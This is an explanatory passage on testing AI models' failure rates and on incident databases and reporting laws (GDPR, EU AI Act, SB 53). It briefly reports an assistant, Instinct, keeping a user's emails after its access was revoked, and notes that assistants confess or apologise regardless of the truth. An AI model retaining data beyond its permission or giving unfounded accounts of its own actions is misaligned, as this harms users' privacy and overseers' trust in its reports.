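Even two cards from the same developer can be hard to compare. In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it tests safety at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way, and capabilities at the highest. The original GPT-5.6 card showed how scores changed with the amount of reasoning. Its figures for older models came from recent versions of those models, so they may differ from the figures first published. OpenAI said in the GPT-5.5 card that it ran most tests offline. Such tests may leave out filters and other parts of the live service.

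Comparing companies is harder still, because each mostly runs its detailed tests on its own models. Mowshowitz suggests in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI and Anthropic should test each other's models, since a score means little without a comparison. This would be an improvement for little effort, though each company's test would still reflect its own policy on what an assistant may say.

### When a test finds no failures

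In September 2026 OpenAI added a caution to the alignment results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The arithmetic of rare events supports this. If an assistant fails with probability *p* on each question, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

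(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If an assistant completes 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At any higher rate, more than 95 per cent of such 3,000-test sets would include at least one failure.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
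| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true number may be far below the bound, or even zero. But to rule out more than one disclosure of a stranger's address a day, a developer needs about three million clean tests rather than 3,000.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A developer that asks 30 questions 100 times each runs 3,000 tests but learns about only 30 questions. If the assistant passes every test, it could still fail every time on nearly 10 per cent of the questions that users ask.

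Live traffic has the right mix of questions, but monitoring it has the same limit. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of a day's million answers, and staff find nothing wrong in a random 3,000 of the other 990,000. The filter could still be missing up to about 990 failures a day. Complaints don't reliably show how many it missed, as the dispute over MyCity's feedback figures showed. Staff may also overlook failures in the answers they read, since a wrong phone number looks like a right one.

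### Asking the same question again

Answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose two assistants each fail 10 of 100 questions in one run. Assistant A fails the same ten every time, while assistant B has a one-in-ten chance of failing each question. You can't distinguish them from a single run. In a second run, A fails the same ten questions again, and B fails about ten, only about one of which it failed the first time.

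The difference matters to an operator, because A may only need ten missing pages added to its index, while B's fault is harder to find. A tester who asks B once whether an employer may keep workers' tips has a 90 per cent chance of getting a correct answer and missing the fault. The tester would have to ask 29 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error. If ten employers ask, there is a 65 per cent chance that B misleads at least one of them.

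With a limited budget, asking many different questions once each gives the best estimate of the average failure rate. Questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm are worth asking repeatedly.

### Automated judges

Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so testers increasingly use language models as judges. These work well when the judge has a correct answer to compare with. Suzgun and colleagues had three models from different companies mark 850 free-form answers, and all three agreed on 94.7 per cent of them. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers often report a statistic called kappa:

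κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pairs of judges agreed about 96.5 per cent of the time on average. Two judges who each passed 71 per cent of answers at random would agree about 59 per cent of the time, so κ is about 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Judges agree much less on matters of interpretation. When Suzgun and colleagues had three models sort the errors into eight causes, all three chose the same cause in only 54.5 per cent of cases, and each chose a different one in 9.4 per cent.

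Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right, because they can share a mistake. Ahmed and colleagues got similar overall scores when they averaged the verdicts of judges from three companies, which suggests that the companies' models weren't scoring themselves especially highly. But the judges had wrongly penalised models for explaining CPR, and averaging didn't correct that.

As with content filters, a judge's errors matter most when failures are rare. Let *r* be the judge's recall, *f* the share of good answers that it wrongly fails, and *q* the share of all answers that it fails. The true failure rate is then

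*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose a judge has a recall of 90 per cent and wrongly fails 2 per cent of good answers. If 1 per cent of the assistant's answers are bad, the judge will fail 2.88 per cent of all answers, almost three times the true rate. If the developer then halves the true rate to 0.5 per cent, the judge's figure falls only to 2.44 per cent, which makes the improvement look much smaller than it is.

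The formula can correct for this only if the tester knows *f* precisely. If the judge wrongly failed 1 per cent of good answers instead of 2, the same 2.88 per cent would imply a true rate of 2.1 per cent. People therefore need to check many of the answers the judge passed as well as those it failed.

### Telling a real leak from an invention

Suspected leaks need a different kind of check. Suppose a customer asks an insurer's assistant about a claim, and the assistant replies with details of claim 48213076, made by a Mrs Okafor for £2,140. The assistant may have disclosed another customer's record, or it may have invented one in the usual format.

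The customer might ask, "Did you just show me someone else's data?" The assistant may well apologise and say that it opened the wrong file by mistake. But it is likely to apologise whether or not the accusation is true, so the apology proves nothing, and neither would a denial. The same applies to the supposed admissions that Robby Starbuck got from Google's AI.

A match with a real record is much better evidence, if it is specific enough. If the insurer has a million claims with eight-digit numbers, an invented number has a 1 in 100 chance of belonging to one of them. If about one claimant in 10,000 is called Okafor, the chance that both the number and the name match is about one in a million. The insurer has to do this check itself, and it shouldn't tell the customer the result if that would confirm Mrs Okafor's details. A match also doesn't show how the assistant got the details, which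 could have come from a public web page.

Server logs can show how the information reached the answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that applications should log which documents the system retrieved, how it ranked them, and a hash of each passage. They propose this partly to detect tampering, but the same log would show whether Mrs Okafor's claim entered the context window. The log also has to record when an answer came from a cache, because otherwise it would contain no evidence of a mix-up there.

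The insurer can settle the question more easily by adding a canary, a fictional claim with a unique name and number, to its files. Dragos similarly planted fake secrets in its prompts. If the canary's details appear in a customer's chat, they came from the insurer's files. Other records may still have leaked even if the canary never appears.

The case of Instinct, a personal assistant from Spear Street Technology, shows why such details matter. In August 2026 one of its users, Claire Vo, found that it was still acting on her emails after its access to her Google account had ended. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, states that Instinct continued to access inboxes after users revoked its permission. The AI Incident Database's more careful entry records that Instinct had kept copies of Vo's emails to search later,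 and that continued access to her account was not confirmed.

The last stored email was from before the disconnection, which suggests that Instinct had stopped reading the account, although no newer emails may have arrived. A user in Vo's position could test this by emailing herself an invented phrase after disconnecting, then asking the assistant about it. Keeping the old emails was still a privacy problem, but the remedy is to delete the copies, whereas continued access would have meant that the disconnect button didn't work.

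### Errors and the harm they do

A failure rate measures how often answers are wrong, not how much damage they do. A false answer usually does harm only if somebody believes and acts on it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, so many have little chance of catching a mistake. BBC research cited in the European study found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

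Better assistants may also encourage people to check less. Suzgun and colleagues point out that users are more likely to rely on a system that fails 5 per cent of the time than on one that fails 30 per cent of the time. Suppose users check 80 per cent of answers from the worse system but only 10 per cent from the better one, and that checking catches every error. Unchecked errors then fall by only a quarter, from 6 per cent of answers to 4.5 per cent, even though the error rate falls by five-sixths.

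An assistant can expose more people even as its failure rate falls, if its use grows fast enough. An assistant that discloses a private address in 1 of every 100,000 answers, and gives a million answers a day, exposes ten people a day. If its developer halves the rate while use grows fivefold, the assistant exposes 25 people a day.

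## Recording incidents and the duty to report them

Most test results and conversation logs stay inside the companies that run assistants, so public databases of AI failures rely on what journalists and users publish. Some laws require companies to report certain incidents to an authority, but many of the failures described so far don't meet the legal conditions for required reporting.

### Three public databases

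The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, depends on public submissions and human editors. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out its current rules. Editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or near harm that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI. At least one source must support the account, but the editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true. They add later articles or lawsuits about the same event to the existing record.

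These rules exclude many failures. A wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't count, and neither does an error that stays inside a test. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm, so a case where an assistant's own filter blocks a stranger's address doesn't count. The editors also leave out data exposed by ordinary access-control mistakes if the AI played no part. This rule would probably exclude the open database behind Chat & Ask AI, which held 300 million messages.

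The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a largely automatic alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. In its definitions, an incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard is one that could plausibly have done so. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect them, and damage to property, communities or the environment. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how an entry is made:

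1. A news service groups articles about the same happening into an event, and the monitor collects about 1,000 AI-related events a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
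5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether any of them should be grouped with the new one.

The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. It will probably treat later coverage as a separate event, so a long-running story can count more than once. The OECD doesn't independently verify the news reports.

AIAAIC began in 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and is independent of government and industry. Anyone can submit a case through its *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check it against the repository's criteria. AIAAIC accepts controversies as well as incidents, so an assistant could be listed because people objected to how a company ran it. AIAAIC is particularly interested in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash.

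The databases can classify the same failure differently. OECD's *NYC MyCity Chatbot Gives Dangerous, Illegal Advice to Businesses* labels the New York chatbot's bad guidance an incident because wrong information "could lead to legal or personal consequences". Under the OECD's own definitions, an event that could lead to harm is normally a hazard rather than an incident. An editor applying Atherton and McGregor's rules would look for someone who had acted on one of the chatbot's answers.

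### Why a rising count is not a rising failure rate

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326. These figures cover every kind of AI, including self-driving cars and deepfake scams, so they are weak evidence about assistants in particular.

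Even a count restricted to assistants would combine three quantities:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harmful failures per use × share of those failures recorded

The count rose by 55 per cent between 2024 and 2025. This doesn't show whether failures per use rose or fell, because the database contains neither the number of uses nor the share of failures that editors recorded. If that share stayed the same, failures per use would have fallen by about 22 per cent had use doubled, and risen had use grown by less than 55 per cent.

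The share of incidents recorded also varies between places and subjects. Stanford HAI points out that the AI Incident Database favours English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's multilingual system covers more, but it still records only incidents that somebody has published a story about. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are growing as a share of coverage, some are shrinking, and others come and go. A theme's share can shrink while the harm continues.

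Changes in method make comparisons over time even harder. The OECD replaced its older classification software in November 2024 and is reclassifying earlier entries. According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), editors of the AI Incident Database keep adding incidents from past years. Last year's total will therefore probably grow.

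### What the Grok entry leaves out

An incident entry may contain little information, as the OECD's entry on Grok's disclosure of home addresses shows. *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* classifies the case as an incident that harmed "human or fundamental rights" and affected the general public. It lists Grok's business function as citizen or customer service, which poorly describes a general-purpose assistant on a social network.

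According to the AI-written explanation, the harm had already happened because Grok had released the details. That is reasonable for privacy, though journalists received the addresses and the entry doesn't identify anyone whom a stranger then visited or harassed. The entry links to five Spanish-language articles. Three have almost the same headline and are probably versions of one news agency story, so the vote among articles may have counted the same text three times.

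Anyone trying to prevent a repeat would need more information than this. The table compares what outsiders know about the case with what xAI could add.

| Detail | What outsiders know | What xAI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | The journalists tested Grok in December 2025 | The exact model, its instructions and whether web search was on |
| Prompt | A name followed by "address" was enough | Other wordings that had the same effect |
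| Number affected | Grok gave current home addresses for 10 of 33 people | An estimate from its logs of how many addresses reached ordinary users, and in how many conversations |
| Cause | Probably live search of data brokers' pages | A record of the pages Grok read |
| Correction | Grok refused one journalist's request in May 2026 | What the company changed, when, and how it retested |

The number of people affected matters most for judging severity, and only xAI could estimate it. The company would have to search stored conversations, which is another use of personal data, but it could report totals without revealing who asked. A public report should also describe the prompts without the real names in them, because the names would direct readers to the same people.

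A standard form could collect the same details about every incident. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident, including its title, summary, country, industry and affected stakeholders. Countries would use the same basic description but decide for themselves which incidents companies must report and what happens next. The OECD wants the results to help governments identify high-risk systems and emerging risks.

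The framework is guidance and doesn't require any company to fill in the form. It also can't supply facts that only the company has. The OECD's monitor already uses some of the criteria, but its software fills them in from news articles, so the Grok entry has a harm type but no model version.

### When a disclosure is a data breach

The GDPR, the European data protection law, contains the reporting duty most likely to apply when an assistant reveals personal details. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. A breach can occur without an attacker, for example when a server sends Anna's chat titles to Ben.

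The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. It must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report. A supplier that discovers a breach must tell its business customer without undue delay.

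Suppose the firm with the forgotten salary spreadsheet learns at 4 p.m. on a Friday that its assistant has told a team leader what three colleagues earn. Unless it concludes that the risk is low, it has until 4 p.m. on Monday to notify the authority, because the weekend counts. It can send what it knows and add the rest later. If only the team leader saw the figures and told the firm at once, the firm might reasonably record the breach without reporting it. But everyone at the firm has been able to open the file since 2019, so the firm should first check who else has opened it.

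The Copilot fault is a weaker case, because Copilot apparently showed users only emails they were already allowed to read.

Memorised public data is harder to classify. Suppose a model learned a swimming coach's address from a public web page and gives it to a stranger. Nobody bypassed a security measure, and the developer chose to train on the page, so it is difficult to identify a breach of security. The disclosure may still violate other parts of the GDPR, which also protects personal data that is already public. The argument for a breach is stronger if the developer had a filter that was supposed to block home addresses and it failed, because the filter was arguably one of the developer's security measures. It is stronger still if the address came from private messages, as Lee Luda's data did.

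In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting a breach to 96 hours and requiring a report only when the breach is likely to create a high risk. Under that rule, companies would not have to report many minor leaks to anyone.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy tested the notification duty after a fault in March 2023 showed ChatGPT users other people's chat titles and payment details. OpenAI notified the Irish data protection authority on 23 March, three days after the fault, with a breakdown of the people potentially affected in each EU country. The next day it published an explanation and emailed those people, including 440 in Italy. It did not notify the Italian authority, the Garante, which opened its investigation after reading press reports.

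OpenAI said it had assumed in good faith that Ireland would share the information. The GDPR lets a company with a main establishment in the EU deal mostly with one lead authority, but OpenAI had no EU establishment when it sent the notice. It incorporated its Irish subsidiary the next day, 24 March. Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) therefore found that OpenAI should have notified Italy directly.

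The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, but only €320,000, about 2 per cent, was for the missing notification. Another €9 million was for matters such as the legal basis for training and the lack of age checks. The remaining €5.68 million was for failing to run a public information campaign as ordered. The Garante rated the seriousness of the notification failure as low because few Italians were potentially affected, the data was not especially sensitive, OpenAI fixed the bug quickly, and it had told another authority.

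On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome (2026) annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The Irish authority had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, but the court held that any case without a final decision had to move to Ireland, whatever the violation. Other European authorities had already sent their files there.

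The Court of Rome did not rule on whether OpenAI should have notified Italy in 2023. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged violations. Until that authority or a court rules on them, the case offers little guidance on what an AI company has to report.

In its charges, the Garante treated OpenAI's emails to users as a sign that the company considered the risk high, since the GDPR requires such messages only for high-risk breaches. OpenAI replied that it had sent them voluntarily. If authorities treat voluntary warnings as admissions, lawyers may advise other companies not to send them.

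### Serious incidents under AI laws

Laws written for AI set their own conditions for reporting. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Privacy is a fundamental right, so a leak of personal data could meet this definition.

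But the main duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems. An assistant that screens job applicants or helps decide who receives welfare benefits can count as high-risk. An airline's customer service chatbot, a workplace search assistant and a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT normally don't. If two providers' assistants leaked the same address, only one provider might have to report it.

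The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty has little practical effect until those rules apply.

The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it treats as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice gives signatories deadlines of two to 15 days. The duty could apply to a general-purpose assistant if its model caused a serious breach of fundamental rights, but it isn't clear how many addresses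 the assistant would have to disclose for the breach to count as serious.

American state laws cover much larger disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report "critical safety incidents". These include death or injury resulting from theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as help with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar focus. An assistant could reveal thousands of home addresses or misstate employment law for years without its developer having to report it under either law.

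The table sets out what each duty would mean for an assistant that disclosed a private person's home address.

| Law | Deadline | Would the disclosure qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 72 hours | Usually, if it came from private records and put the person at risk. Doubtful if it came from a public page. |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most widespread cases or critical infrastructure | Possibly, once the high-risk rules apply |
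| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Without undue delay | Possibly, if serious enough |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | No |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | No |

These laws do not cover most wrong guidance. MyCity's answer about tips contained no personal data, and the chatbot did not decide anybody's rights. Any loss to workers would be a matter for civil liability, and nobody would have had to report the error to a regulator.

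### What companies disclose voluntarily

Companies sometimes publish an explanation anyway. The table compares three of the better-known ones.

| | OpenAI, March 2023 | xAI, July 2025 | Microsoft, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A bug in a named software library | Old instructions added by an update | "A code issue" |
| Duration | Nine hours for the payment details | About 16 hours | No start date |
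| Number affected | 1.2 per cent of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers | Not given | Not given |
| Correction | A check on who owns cached data | Removal of the instructions | A fix released in stages |

OpenAI's account is the most useful of the three because other developers using the same library could have checked their own services, and readers could judge the scale of the incident. In all three cases, users or customers had already noticed the fault, so the companies could hardly have stayed silent. A company that discovers a leak before anyone else has more reason to fix it without disclosing it.

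Service notices are also weak as public records because companies write them to tell current customers whether a product works. Companies may show them only to those customers, so a person whose details an assistant disclosed may never see the notice if they are not a customer.

Bug-reporting schemes invite outsiders to find faults, often for payment. They work well for a misconfigured database, which an outsider can demonstrate and a developer can fix. They work less well for bad answers, which may not recur and which the developer may not consider faults. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, a researcher who found another user's payment details could qualify for a reward. The scheme excluded the content of the model's answers, such as a murder ChatGPT had invented, and OpenAI directed those complaints to a separate form.

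### The case for wider mandatory reporting

The strongest reason to require more reports is that companies hold information that public databases lack. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a presentation for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, argues that a mandatory repository under federal oversight would provide first-hand, validated reports. It also suggests linking incidents to government registers of AI systems so that investigators could trace a system's history.

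Companies shouldn't be the only ones reporting incidents. The man whose mobile number Meta's assistant gave out as a train helpline could know about the error before Meta did. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public, all using the same basic components. An authority could then match someone's complaint about unwanted calls with the company's record of the answer that caused them.

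Opponents object first to the burden. A developer with thousands of engineers can investigate an incident within days, but a housing association that bought its assistant may not know which model the assistant uses. Overlapping laws can also require the same company to describe one event in different ways to different authorities. A common form would reduce the duplication, and a law could put most of the work on the developer or on large operators. Small operators would still have to tell their supplier that something had gone wrong.

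Deciding how much of a report to keep secret is harder. A detailed report may reveal a weakness that other services haven't fixed, along with trade secrets and the victim's personal details. Confidential reporting keeps these details from the public and may make companies more candid, but it gives other developers little to learn from. As a compromise, California exempts SB 53 reports from public records requests and requires a state agency to publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. That seems sensible for catastrophic risks, but an annual summary would come too late for a faulty software library, so the authority should be able to issue a warning as soon as a fix exists.

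*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices in designing such a system, including the policy goal and who submits reports. The goal affects how much punishment makes sense. If an authority mainly wants to learn about faults, it should rarely fine a company for an honest mistake that the company reported promptly. If it wants to hold companies responsible, it may need fines, and companies will then have their lawyers write the reports.

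The third objection is over-reporting, and the arithmetic supports it. The content filter in the earlier example raised 10,094 alarms in a million answers, of which 95 were real disclosures. If the assistant gave a million answers a day and its operator had to report every alarm, the authority would receive about 3.7 million reports a year from that company alone. At a minute each, reading them would take more than 61,000 hours, or a year's work for about 35 people. Regulators already struggle with smaller numbers. Portugal's data protection authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, according to PPC Land.

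A higher threshold for individual reports would avoid most of this. A developer could report individual incidents when an assistant had exposed many people or put someone in danger, and publish regular totals for the rest. In the example, it would disclose about 35,000 confirmed exposures among 365 million answers and estimate from a sample how many the filter had missed. Unlike the public databases, these totals would include the number of uses, so readers could calculate a failure rate and see whether it was falling.
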